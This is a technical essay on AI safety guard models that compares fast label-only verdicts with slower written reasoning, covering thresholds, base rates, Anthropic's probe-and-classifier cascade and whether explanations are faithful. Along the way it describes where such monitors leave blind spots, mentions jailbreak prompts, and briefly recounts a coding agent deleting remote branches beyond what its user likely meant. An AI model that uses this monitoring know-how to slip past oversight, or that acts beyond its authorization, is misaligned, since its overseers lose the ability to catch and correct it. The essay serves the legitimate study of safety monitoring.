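# When a fast safety classifier and its slower explaining counterpart disagree

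## What a safety classifier does and what written reasoning adds

A safety classifier is a program that reads a text, or a description of an action an AI system is about to take, and decides whether it breaks a set of rules. Companies that run chatbots and AI agents use these classifiers to block dangerous requests to the main model and dangerous answers from it. Many classifiers are now language models, which can either output a label such as "safe" or "unsafe" within a few hundredths of a second, or write a paragraph or more of reasoning along with the label. Some systems do both. The two labels sometimes disagree, and someone then has to decide which one to use.

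A *guard model* is a model used only to judge whether a text or an action breaks a safety policy. Its *verdict* is the label it gives: safe or unsafe, allow or block. The *fast path* gives a verdict without written reasoning, while the *slow path* also writes reasoning or an explanation, before or after the verdict. "Unsafe" and "block" count as positive results, so a false positive is a harmless case that the guard model flags.

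### Requests, answers and actions

Older tools for moderating online posts scored a text the same way whether a person or an AI system had written it. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) separated the user's request from the model's answer, because users mostly ask for information and AI systems mostly supply it. In the paper's example, a user makes a safe request about how to buy a tiger in America, and the assistant gives an unsafe answer that recommends stealing one from a zoo. Google's guard models, introduced in *ShieldGemma* (2024), apply differently worded rules to requests and answers. A request breaks the policy if it contains harmful content or tries to elicit it, while an answer breaks it only if the chatbot itself produces harmful content.

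A guard can also judge the actions of an agent, which is a model that runs commands and edits files on someone's behalf. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a guard that checks a coding agent's proposed commands before they run. In one incident from the company's internal log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the remote server, though the user may have meant only the local copies. Such a command contains no offensive wording, so the guard has to work out what it would do and whether the user authorized it.

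All of these verdicts depend on a policy. Llama Guard's input includes its policy, a numbered list of categories with a description of what each one allows and forbids. During training, Meta's team sometimes deleted the category that an example violated and changed the correct label to "safe", so that the model would learn to apply only the rules in its input. Those rules can be hard to guess. Under Llama Guard's own policy, an entirely supportive reply to a person who expresses an intent to self-harm still counts as a violation unless it links to health resources.

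Other classifiers are never given the written policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the traditional method, in which people label thousands of examples under a written policy and the classifier infers the rule from the examples. Changing the policy then means retraining the classifier. Such a classifier and a model that reads the policy may conflict just because they apply different rules. A *verdict disagreement*, in the strict sense, requires opposite labels for the same input under the same policy.

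### From token probabilities to a label

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Before each token it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Meta's team chose "safe" and "unsafe" as Llama Guard's possible first outputs because each is a single token, which means that the probability of that first token can serve as a score. ShieldGemma answers "Yes" or "No" to the question of whether a text violates a given rule, and its developers turn the two likelihoods into a probability of violation:

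$$\text{score} = \frac{\exp(LL(\text{Yes})/T) + \alpha}{\exp(LL(\text{Yes})/T) + \exp(LL(\text{No})/T) + 2\alpha}$$

Here *LL* is the logarithm of the token's probability. Raising *T* above 1, or α above 0, pulls the score toward one half, which makes the guard look less certain. Google's team set *T* to 1 and α to 0 for its benchmark results, which reduces the formula to the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.30 and "No" 0.60, with the rest spread over irrelevant tokens, the score is 0.30 / 0.90, or about 0.33.

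To turn a score into a label, someone has to pick a *threshold*, the score above which the system flags a case. At the common default of 0.5, the example gets the label "safe". If an operator sets the threshold at 0.3, perhaps for a children's product, the same model labels the same text "unsafe". So when two paths give conflicting labels, some of the conflicts will come from where the operator set the thresholds and would disappear if the operator moved them.

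The slow path can also produce a score. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) ran the same models with and without reasoning. Without reasoning, they supplied the opening of the answer field and read the probabilities of "Safe" and "Unsafe" as the next token. With reasoning, they let the model finish its reasoning first, then did the same. Both modes give a number between 0 and 1, so a threshold can be applied to either.

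### Why false alarms pile up when harm is rare

Take 10,000 cases, 10 of them harmful, and a guard that catches nine of the ten while flagging 5 percent of everything harmless.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | 500 | 9,490 | 9,990 |
| Total | 509 | 9,491 | 10,000 |

*Recall* is the share of harmful cases that the guard flags, here 90 percent, and the *miss rate* is the other 10 percent. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 500 of 9,990, or 5 percent. Even with these rates, only nine of the 509 flagged cases are harmful, about one in 57, because the *base rate*, the share of harmful cases in the traffic, is 0.1 percent. If the false positive rate were 0.5 percent with the same recall, there would be 50 false alarms, and about one flagged case in seven would be harmful.

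This is often hard to see in published benchmark scores, because benchmarks contain a far larger share of harmful content than ordinary traffic does. Nearly half of the 13,997 prompts in Llama Guard's dataset were unsafe, as were about four in ten of ShieldGemma's 4,500 test examples. The usual measure is the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, on a scale from 0 to 100. The guard in the table would score about 92 on a test set that is half harmful, but it scores about 3.5 on the traffic in the table.

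Chegini and colleagues say the false positive rate required in deployment is "often below 1%". An operator can reach that rate by raising the threshold, but this lowers recall. On ToxicChat, a benchmark built from user queries to a chatbot, their fine-tuned reasoning guard caught 88.4 percent of the toxic cases at the default threshold, with a false positive rate of 6.7 percent. When they raised the threshold to hold the false positive rate to 5 percent, recall fell to 74.3 percent. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, recall was 27.3 percent.

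Human reviewers do not reliably catch dangerous actions if most of what they see is harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or refused the agent's commands while working on coding tasks. Once in each session, the experimenters replaced the text of a prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier prompts. Anthropic was arguing for a product that replaces such prompts, and people in a test environment may take less care than they would with their own files. Still, the decline fits the expectation that people become less careful after approving many commands without consequence.

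### What reasoning is supposed to add

*Chain of thought* is text in which a model works through a problem step by step before it answers. Each token that the model writes becomes part of its input for the next, so it can build on intermediate results. The order matters. ShieldGemma's instructions ask for the one-word verdict first and a step-by-step check of it afterwards, but a model generates text from left to right, and steps that come after the first token cannot change it. (Google in any case trained the model to output only the one word.)

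The first guards built on large language models, including Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, gave only labels. In January 2025, *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduced a guard that reasons before it gives a label. The researchers argued that label-only guards had limited accuracy, gave no explanation, and had trouble with harms outside a fixed list of categories. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write the reasoning for about 127,000 labeled examples, some 460,000 steps in all. They then trained Llama models of three sizes to produce the reasoning followed by the label. In a further round of training, they collected cases where the model's repeated attempts were sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and taught it to prefer the right ones.

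GuardReasoner writes its reasoning before its verdict, but it learned to do so from arguments that GPT-4o wrote after receiving each example with its correct label. GPT-4o's task was to supply steps that led to that label.

The largest GuardReasoner averaged an F1 of 84.09 over 13 benchmarks, against 63.25 for Llama Guard 3, a label-only guard of the same size. The two models also differ in training data, so the gap of almost 21 points can't be attributed to reasoning alone. The GuardReasoner team's own label-only model scored 78.89 when trained on part of the same data but 67.48 when trained on the full mixture, a drop odd enough to make it a weak baseline. Na (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, training one small Llama model twice on the GuardReasoner data, with and without the reasoning, and changing nothing else. The model scored 81.35 with reasoning and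 81.42 without. The claim that reasoning makes the label more accurate is therefore in dispute.

Reasoning also lets a guard apply a new written policy as soon as it is written. This is the main attraction of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, although OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better. Human reviewers can check the guard's explanations, too. In the GuardReasoner paper, three annotators relabeled cases where the guard contradicted the official benchmark label, with the guard's explanation in view. With the new labels, the guard's F1 on harmful requests rose from 81.09 to 89.92, while Llama Guard 3's rose by less than one point. Some of the original labels were surely wrong. But the annotators saw only cases that the official labels had counted against the guard, and they saw its argument while they decided, so the experiment can't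 show how much of the gain came from fixing wrong labels and how much from the guard persuading the annotators.

### What it costs

Each token a model writes requires its own pass through the network. A guard that writes *T* tokens of reasoning before its verdict makes at least *T* + 1 passes, while a classifier can answer after one. Na calculates that a chain of about a hundred tokens takes roughly a hundred times the computation. Measured slowdowns are usually smaller, because a model stores its work on earlier tokens and reuses it. The guard in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) writes a case for "safe", a case for "unsafe" and then a deliberation. It took 0.664 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.067 for a guard without reasoning on the same hardware.

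Timings depend heavily on the set-up. *GuardReasoner* reports that its largest model wrote 260 tokens per query, compared with 17 for the label-only version, but took only 36 milliseconds instead of 14. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) timed the same model at 792 milliseconds, against 29 for Llama Guard 3. The 36-millisecond figure is probably an average over many queries that the serving software handled together. If so, it is useful for estimating an operator's electricity bill but doesn't show how long a user waits for the whole chain of reasoning.

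Delay matters most when a guard checks an answer as it appears on the screen. A guard on requests runs once, before the model starts, but a guard on answers has to keep pace with the text. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) describes a single-pass guard that runs again after every sentence and cuts the answer off at the first harmful one. It ran about 150 times faster than the reasoning guard in the comparison, which could not have kept up. Reasoning also adds to computing costs. OpenAI disclosed that safety reasoning took as much as 16 percent of total computing power in some of its launches.

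Because of drawbacks like these, developers moved toward guards that offer both a fast verdict and written reasoning. The guard in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) gives its verdict in the first token and explains it only on request. Anthropic's guard for coding agents reasons only about actions that a one-token check has flagged. More recent designs, such as REALGUARD and the guard in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), reason in internal numerical states that nobody can read and generate a readable version when an auditor asks for one.

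A system that can produce both a quick verdict and a written explanation of the same case raises four questions. How often do the two paths give opposite labels? When they do, which path should decide what happens to the request, answer or action being checked? Is the explanation *faithful*, meaning it names what produced the quick verdict, or is it only convincing? And what can the people who oversee the system infer from a disagreement: that the case is hard, that the policy is vague, that one of the paths is failing, or not much?

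## Ways of pairing the two paths, and the disagreements each allows

Verdicts can conflict only if the system computes more than one. Some guards that offer a quick label and written reasoning compute a single verdict and then explain it. Others compute a second verdict only for cases selected by a check that uses less compute. Five guards from 2025 and 2026 cover the main arrangements. They differ in what they compute, in what order, and how much of the first result the second step receives.

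### One model with a reasoning switch

The chipmaker NVIDIA released Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B in November 2025. According to NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B Overview*, it is a version of Google's small open model Gemma 3, trained to judge requests and answers under whatever policy the operator supplies. The operator puts the policy, the user's request and the chatbot's answer into one prompt, which ends with a command that turns reasoning on or off. The model writes one label for the request and one for the answer, adding a sentence of reasoning before them only when reasoning is on.

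In one of NVIDIA's examples, a user asks how to shoplift without getting caught and the assistant refuses. In its reasoning sentence, the safety model puts the request under illegal activity and notes that the answer is a refusal. It then labels the request "harmful" and the answer "unharmful". These opposite labels don't conflict because they apply to different texts.

An operator who wants both a fast and a reasoned verdict on the same text has to run Nemotron twice. Neither run has access to the other's output. Both use the same weights and policy, and their prompts differ only in the final command, which switches between the two modes. If the operator also rules out random variation, any difference between the labels must come from that command.

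Few operators will make this comparison, though. In NVIDIA's set-up guide, *Deploy Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B*, reasoning is a single true-or-false setting for the whole deployment, and the sample configuration leaves it off. An operator who follows the guide therefore gets only one mode's verdict on each text.

Average F1 scores for the two modes are close. NVIDIA reports 84.8 without reasoning and 84.2 with it on standard safety benchmarks, and 85.7 and 86.8 on tests with custom policies. The modes can still disagree often, because each may fail on different cases. The successor model, described in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026), keeps the reasoning switch and has larger gaps on some custom policies. It scored 86 without reasoning and 73 with it under a film production policy, and 72 without and 83 with under a game development policy. With gaps that large,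 the two modes must have given opposite labels to some of the same texts.

### A verdict first, an explanation on request

Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard gives its verdict before its reasoning. Its prompt lists "safe" and 28 kinds of risk, each with a short code, such as "med" for medicine. The model's first output token is one of these codes, and the probability of that token serves as the verdict's confidence score.

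The operator's software then labels a text unsafe only if the code stands for a risk and the code's probability reaches the threshold for that category. For the benchmark results in *YuFeng-XGuard*, Alibaba's team set the threshold at 0.5 for requests and 0.8 for answers.

The sample code published with *YuFeng-XGuard-Reason* limits output to one token by default, so the model stops after the classification code. If the operator raises the limit to 200 tokens, the model then writes an explanation. The classification code is now part of its input, and training has rewarded it for explanations that fit that code. The model has no access to the threshold, which the operator's software applies separately.

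The model also doesn't revisit the label after explaining it. The sample code always takes the most probable token, so a request for an explanation produces the same first token as before. If an operator collects 10,000 explained cases and finds no verdict disagreement among them, that result follows from the design. It doesn't show whether reasoning would have led to the same labels, because the model never reasoned before giving a verdict.

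YuFeng-XGuard can produce a real second verdict if the operator turns on a setting, off by default, that puts the explanation before the code. Alibaba's team compared the two orders on multilingual requests, using models trained on part of the data. F1 was 76.25 with the code first and 74.19 with the explanation first, so the labels differed on at least some requests.

Ant Group, another Chinese technology company, built a guard that can review its own first verdict. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a model that starts with a provisional verdict of "safe" or "unsafe". In hybrid mode, the model stops there if its confidence in that verdict is high enough. Otherwise, it checks the content against the policy in writing and gives a second verdict. The second verdict is not independent, because the first stays in the model's context throughout the review. Hybrid mode also skips the review when the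 first verdict is confident but wrong.

Both verdicts are in the same output. inclusionAI's *SingGuard* model card shows the provisional verdict on the first line, the reasoning below it, and the final risk category inside a tag at the end. If the first line is "unsafe" and the tag contains "Safe", a program that reads the first line will block the text, while one that reads the tag will let it through. The operator has to decide in advance which verdict to use.

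### Two models in a cascade

A *cascade* is a sequence of checks in which a later check receives only what an earlier one passes on. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes the cascade that Anthropic built to stop its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

The first check is a *linear probe*. While Claude writes an answer, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, its *activations*. The probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds up the results. The sum is a *logit*, a score where 0 means even odds of harm and a positive number means harm is more likely than not. Claude already computes the activations to write its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs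 about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate classifier would need about 8 billion.

If the probe's score goes above a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a separate classifier, which Anthropic made from its small model Claude Haiku 4.5. This classifier works from the text of the request and the answer. It doesn't receive the probe's score, but the final score includes both:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55 \cdot z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45 \cdot z_{\text{classifier}}$$

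In a system that blocks answers with a final score above 0, suppose the probe's logit is 2 (about an 88 percent probability of harm) and the classifier's is −1 (about 27 percent). The final score is 0.65, so the system blocks the answer, although the classifier alone would have let it through. With the same probe logit, the answer would pass only if the classifier's logit were below about −2.4. Because the final score includes the probe's, anyone who compares the final verdict with the probe's will underestimate how often the probe and the classifier conflict.

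Anthropic has good reason to combine the probe with the classifier, because they tend to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from people hired to break the system, the probe's ranking of cases correlated less with the classifier's than the rankings of two text classifiers did with each other. A weighted average of the probe and the classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone.

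Anthropic tested the cascade on a month of real traffic from December 2025, in a shadow deployment alongside the live service. The probe escalated about 5.5 percent of the traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05 percent, or roughly one in 110 of the escalated exchanges. The other 109 aren't verdict disagreements, because a probe score above the threshold means only that an exchange deserves a closer check, which is a weaker claim than "unsafe". A cascade can have a low first threshold because an escalation, unlike a refusal, doesn't interrupt the user. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares escalation to passing a request to a manager.

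The remaining 94.5 percent of the traffic got only the probe's verdict. The classifier might have flagged some of it, but the cascade never sends it there. An operator can therefore find cases in the cascade's records that the probe escalated and the classifier cleared, but not cases that the probe wrongly let through. To find those, the operator would have to send a random sample of the unescalated traffic to the classifier.

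Neither stage of the cascade writes any reasoning, so strictly speaking both are fast paths, though one uses much more compute than the other. Claude Code's auto mode has the same two-stage layout, but its second stage is a reasoning model.

### Reasoning in internal vectors

*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, a 2026 paper from a University of Arizona team, presents LR-GUARD, a guard that learned from the same team's dual-hypothesis guard. It keeps that guard's three stages (the case for "safe", the case for "unsafe" and the deliberation) but does not write them out as text.

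To do this, the system adds 32 special tokens to the end of each prompt: eight for the safe case, eight for the unsafe case and 16 for the deliberation. Each token is a *vector*, a list of numbers whose values the team set through training, and doesn't stand for a word. The model processes the prompt and all 32 tokens in a single pass. Each token can draw on the ones before it, so the deliberation tokens can use the results of both cases. The model then writes "safe" or "unsafe" as the winner, followed by a short record with the final label and, for an unsafe request, the exact phrases that make it unsafe.

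If an auditor wants to read the reasoning, a separate set of added weights turns one of the three stages into text. These weights use the internal states the model stored while processing the prompt, up to the end of that stage. The text is generated after the decision and doesn't affect it.

LR-GUARD reconstructs its deliberation from states stored before the verdict, so the component that writes the text isn't given the final label and has to reach its own conclusion, which can be wrong. In the team's check of 100 examples, that conclusion matched the final label in 85. YuFeng-XGuard's explanation, by contrast, starts from the label and only has to support it.

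LR-GUARD is reported to be 19.4 times as fast as the guard it learned from, taking 505 milliseconds per prompt instead of 9,821. That guard writes long reasoning and was handling one prompt at a time. In batches of 50, the speed-up fell to 10.9-fold. Most of LR-GUARD's 505 milliseconds went into writing the record, and producing only the winner took 70. With the readable text included, LR-GUARD needed about 2.8 seconds and was 3.5 times as fast as its teacher. It therefore keeps most of its speed advantage as long as people rarely request that text.

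### Three kinds of disagreement

A verdict disagreement requires two verdicts. A *text-label contradiction*, in which the written reasoning supports one label and the system outputs the other, can occur with only one verdict or when both paths output the same label. In another kind of disagreement, the labels match and the explanation supports them but misstates what caused the verdict.

| Guard | What the second step receives from the first | Verdict disagreement | Text-label contradiction | Matching label, misstated cause |
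|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | Nothing | If the operator runs both modes | With reasoning on | Possible |
| YuFeng-XGuard | The code, without the threshold | Only if the operator also runs it with the explanation first | Possible | Possible |
| SingGuard | The provisional verdict | When confidence is low, or in its full reasoning mode | Possible | Possible |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | The exchange; the final score also includes the probe's | Between probe and classifier, on escalated exchanges | No, as there is no text | No, as there is no text |
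| LR-GUARD | Internal states from before the verdict | Only against another guard | Once someone requests the text | Possible |

LR-GUARD writes two labels, the winner and the one in the final record, and the two could differ. But the model writes the second label with the first in its context and no reasoning in between, so a mismatch would be more an output error than a conflict between two ways of judging.

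Some contradictions between text and label come from how an operator sets up a guard. In one example from *YuFeng-XGuard-Reason*, a user asks how to make a bomb and the assistant refuses. The operator has widened the policy on dangerous weapons to cover any topic related to bombs, even if the assistant refuses. The model's top code is correctly "dangerous weapons", with a probability of 0.681, against 0.172 for "safe". But with the 0.8 threshold that Alibaba's team used for answers, the operator's software would label the exchange "safe". An explanation would follow from the code, so it would presumably give reasons why the exchange breaks the rule, and an auditor would see that it contradicts the label.

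Contradictions are also easy to overlook. A sample program in NVIDIA's guide deletes the reasoning before looking for the label. An operator who uses it and keeps only the result won't notice when the reasoning supports "harmless" but the label is "harmful".

An automated search for contradictions can also report one where there is none, if it judges an explanation by its opening. Under its default policy, YuFeng-XGuard gives the refused bomb request the code for "safe". Its explanation first describes the request as dangerous and as promoting illegal activity, and only then gives the reason for the label, which is that the assistant refused.

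Misstated causes are harder to find because nothing in the output looks wrong. In another example from *YuFeng-XGuard*, an operator bans sensual descriptions that use more than three adjectives for a body part such as the collarbone. The test sentence has "delicate, slender, porcelain-white fingers" moving along the "smooth, elegant curve" of a collarbone. The model flags it with 0.90 confidence. Its explanation puts the number of adjectives describing the collarbone at four but lists five, three of which describe the fingers.

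The explanation is plainly inaccurate, but it may still be faithful. An internal miscount of this kind may have produced the verdict, in which case the explanation describes a real mistake. Or the model may have reacted to the intimate tone and added the adjectives afterwards because the policy mentions them. The text would be the same in both cases, so it can't show whether the explanation is faithful. An accurate explanation has the same problem, since it can describe the input correctly and still leave out what decided the verdict.

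Suppose an operator runs Nemotron with reasoning off, and an auditor later reruns the disputed cases with reasoning on. If the labels match, the auditor may mistake the new sentence for the reason behind the original verdict. The original run produced no such sentence and may have reached the same label by another route.

### Differences that only look like disagreement

Opposite labels count as a verdict disagreement only if the rest of the set-up is the same. Thresholds are the most obvious thing to check. Before Cunningham and colleagues compared their probe with text classifiers, they set each threshold so that the classifier refused 0.1 percent of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. That way, none could look better just because its threshold was stricter.

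Random sampling is another source of disagreement. A language model can either take the most probable token each time or draw one at random according to the probabilities. NVIDIA's examples on the model card turn the randomness off, but the sample configuration in its set-up guide has it on, at a temperature of 0.6. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely. If the model gives "harmful" 60 percent and "unharmful" 40 percent, a temperature of 0.6 changes this to about 66 and 34. Two runs of the same mode will then disagree about 45 percent of the time (2 × 0.66 × 0.34), so an operator who compares one fast run with one reasoned run on such a case learns very little. The operator can address this by turning sampling off or running each mode many times.

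Software can also create a disagreement. The same configuration cuts the model off after 400 tokens. NVIDIA offers operators with their own label format a sample program that deletes the reasoning and returns "safe" if it can't find a label. If the model's output is cut off before the label, the reasoned verdict would be recorded as "safe", perhaps next to a fast verdict of "unsafe". This should be rare with one sentence of reasoning, but the risk is greater with guards that write at length.

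The two paths may also have received different inputs. Anthropic gives the example of an answer about how to use food flavorings, which looks harmless unless the user's request set up "food flavorings" as code for chemical reagents. Anthropic's earlier system checked requests and answers separately, while the newer one reads each answer together with the request. If one path gets the whole exchange and the other gets only the answer, opposite labels may both be reasonable. The same applies when one path judges a partial answer and the other judges the finished one.

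The effect of a policy's wording is easy to mistake for the effect of reasoning, as could happen with an example in the documentation for NVIDIA's newer guard. A user asks for guidance on using supplements to reduce their cholesterol. NVIDIA says the guard would label this request unsafe under the default policy, but safe under a custom policy that allows general health and diet advice. The sample code for the default policy has reasoning off, and the sample code for the custom policy has it on. Someone who ran the request through both samples as printed would get "unsafe" from the fast mode and "safe" from the reasoning mode, even though the change came from the policy.

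### One request through all five guards

The cholesterol question is a good test of the definitions if the policy is the same in every case. Suppose the policy is to flag requests for personal medical advice and allow general questions about health and diet. The question is borderline because the user mentions their own cholesterol but may only want general information. The outputs below are hypothetical.

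With reasoning off, Nemotron labels the request "harmful". With reasoning on, it generates a sentence stating that the user wants general dietary information, which the policy allows, and then labels the request "unharmful". If sampling was off in both runs, this is a verdict disagreement. If the same reasoning sentence were followed by the label "harmful", the two modes would agree, and a count of verdict disagreements would miss the contradiction between the reasoning and the label.

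Or suppose that both modes return "harmful" and the explanatory sentence attributes the verdict to the mention of cholesterol, as a medical condition. The operator replaces "supplements" with "oats", runs the fast mode again and gets "unharmful". The request still mentions cholesterol, so that alone can't have produced the fast verdict. At least as an account of the fast run, the sentence omits the word that made the difference.

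YuFeng-XGuard gives "medicine" a probability of 0.40, "physical health" 0.25 and "safe" 0.30. The two risks together are more than twice as likely as "safe", but the software outputs "safe" because the leading code, "medicine", is below the 0.5 threshold. If the operator asks for an explanation, the model generates one that describes the request as seeking medical advice. This is a text-label contradiction, and a threshold of 0.35 would remove it. A verdict is the label output after the threshold is applied, so there is only one verdict so far and no verdict disagreement. If the operator then runs the model with the explanation first and the leading code is "safe", there is still no verdict disagreement, because both runs output "safe" despite their different leading codes.

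SingGuard first answers "unsafe", but its confidence is below the operator's cut-off, so it goes on to review the request. The review concludes that the user wants general dietary information, and the final answer is "Safe". This is a verdict disagreement, and both verdicts appear in the same output. If the cut-off had been lower than its confidence, the model would have stopped at "unsafe" and given no second verdict.

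Anthropic's cascade would let the request through because its rules are about weapons. For a fair test, the operator would need to train the same design on the medical rule. If the probe's score then stays below the escalation threshold, the request passes on the probe's verdict alone, and nobody knows whether the classifier would have flagged it. If the probe's logit is 1, which we assume is enough to escalate, and the classifier's is −2, the final score is −0.35 and the request still passes. The disagreement is now on record, but neither component produced an explanation, so the record can't show whether the probe reacted to the supplements, the cholesterol or something else.

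LR-GUARD's built-in instruction defines an unsafe request as one that asks for or encourages harmful, illegal, abusive or dangerous actions. It has no medical rule either, so the operator would again have to retrain the guard. Suppose the retrained guard gives "safe" as both the winner and the final label, but an auditor asks for the deliberation and gets a text-label contradiction: a paragraph with the conclusion that the user wants treatment advice and the unsafe reading is stronger. The reconstruction may have garbled a deliberation that favored "safe", or the internal states may have leaned towards "unsafe" before the last step produced "safe". The auditor still has only one verdict. To find out whether written reasoning would have changed it, they would have to run a guard that reasons in text, such as LR-GUARD's own teacher, and wait almost ten seconds for the answer.

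## How often the two verdicts differ

An operator can measure how often the two paths disagree by running both on the same cases under the same policy and sorting the results into four groups. Suppose the test set has 1,000 requests, half of them harmful.

| | Slow path: unsafe | Slow path: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast path: unsafe | 430 | 40 | 470 |
| Fast path: safe | 30 | 500 | 530 |
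| Total | 460 | 540 | 1,000 |

The paths disagree on 70 of the 1,000 requests, a raw rate of 7 percent. The two kinds of disagreement have different consequences, so it helps to separate their rates. The slow path clears 40 of the 470 requests that the fast path flags (8.5 percent) and flags 30 of the 530 that the fast path passes (5.7 percent).

Some of the agreement would occur by chance. Two paths that each flagged half of the requests at random would still agree on about half of them. *Cohen's kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

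$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of cases on which the paths agree, 0.93, and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would agree if each flagged as many cases as it does now but picked them at random. The fast path flags 47 percent and the slow path 46 percent, so *p*<sub>e</sub> is 0.47 × 0.46 + 0.53 × 0.54, or about 0.50. Kappa is then 0.86, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

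### Why one pair of paths can have many rates

The totals in the table combine harmful and harmless requests. Suppose both paths flag 425 of the 500 harmful requests, each flags another 25 alone, and both miss 25. Of the 500 harmless requests, both flag 5, the fast path alone flags 15, and the slow path alone flags 5. Now suppose the same rates hold within each group for 10,000 requests of which only 100 are harmful, a mix closer to ordinary traffic.

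| | Test set, 50 percent harmful | Traffic, 1 percent harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Raw disagreement | 7.0% | 4.1% |
| Fast path's flags that the slow path clears | 8.5% | 62% |
| Fast path's passes that the slow path flags | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| Kappa | 0.86 | 0.46 |

Neither path has changed. The raw disagreement rate falls because the paths disagree less often on harmless requests than on harmful ones. A lower kappa means worse agreement, yet kappa falls too, because both paths now pass nearly everything and would agree on 93 percent of requests by chance. Most of the fast path's flags are now false alarms, and the slow path clears three quarters of those. Figures such as the share of flags overturned by the second stage of Claude Code's auto mode are therefore hard to interpret without the base rate.

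The disagreement rate also depends on the classification threshold. When Chegini and colleagues ran their fine-tuned guard with reasoning, most of its scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9. Without reasoning, more of them fell between 0.3 and 0.7. Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 will therefore probably change more of the fast path's labels than the slow path's.

The wording of a policy can also act as a threshold. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had four small commercial models judge records of what AI agents had done. They replaced a strict policy with a lenient one that covered the same risks, for instance changing "any violation" to "clear and significant violations". Between 32 and 71 percent of the verdicts changed, depending on the model, and all but one of the changes went from unsafe to safe. They deliberately sampled many ambiguous cases,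 so the rates would probably be lower on an ordinary mix of cases.

### How often a path disagrees with itself

A slow path may also give a different verdict when an operator runs it again. Turning off random sampling doesn't fully prevent this, partly because of small differences in how the hardware rounds numbers. Weng and colleagues ran identical prompts three times with sampling off and compared the verdicts in pairs. The verdicts differed in 0.7 percent of pairs for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 6.8 percent for GPT-5.4-mini.

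GPT-5.4-mini at first looked like the least stable of the four models because it gave a different verdict in 7 to 9 percent of cases when the team reworded the policy without changing its meaning. After the team subtracted the 6.8 percent baseline, the average effect of rewording was 1.1 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

The same correction applies to a comparison of fast and slow paths. Suppose two runs of the slow path in the first table disagree on 5 percent of requests, and the fast path always gives the slow path's more common verdict. One run of each would still disagree on between 2.5 and 5 percent of requests. (If the slow path gives its less common verdict with probability *m*, a fast run and a slow run differ with probability *m*. Two slow runs differ with probability 2*m*(1 − *m*), which lies between *m* and 2*m* because *m* is at most one half.) That would leave roughly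 2 to 4.5 points of the table's 7 percent to attribute to a real difference between the paths. Taking the majority verdict of many slow runs would reduce this noise.

Most of this instability comes from close cases. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared two chatbots' answers to 50 prompts, ten times each, with sampling off. It gave the same verdict all ten times on 40 prompts. On the other ten, any two runs differed about a third of the time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a fast grading model, which changed its verdict at least once in five passes on about 3 percent of chemistry grading decisions. Every change was on a decision where the model's average probability was between 0.4 and 0.6. A slower language model in the same paper gave consistent verdicts on 71 of 82 decisions, though on a different selection of material.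 Both experiments tested judgments of answer quality, so the rates may not apply to safety.

Evidence about refusals is more relevant here. Larsen (*The Instability of Safety*, 2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to small open models, five times at each sampling setting, and had another model label each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Qwen3-8B got more than one label on 12.0 percent of the prompts with sampling off and on 18.4 percent at a temperature of 1. Some of these changes came from the labeling model. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable. Fewer than 16 of 20 runs agreed for 89 percent of them, but none of the 15 self-harm requests was that unstable.

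### Thinking on and thinking off

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (June 2026), Princeton researchers Ri, Panigrahi and Arora reduced this kind of noise by sampling 32 answers to every prompt in each mode. They studied chat models that decide whether to refuse a request, not separate guard models. "Thinking" means the reasoning a model writes before its answer.

The team tested four open models: Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, the Allen Institute's Olmo-3-7B-Think, Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The 2,500 harmful prompts consisted of 2,000 jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's safety training, and 500 expert-written prompts about threats to national security and public safety. Another 2,885 prompts were benign, though most looked suspicious. Four guard models voted on whether each answer was a refusal. The team labelled a prompt "refusal" if more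 than half of its 32 answers were refusals, and "compliance" otherwise.

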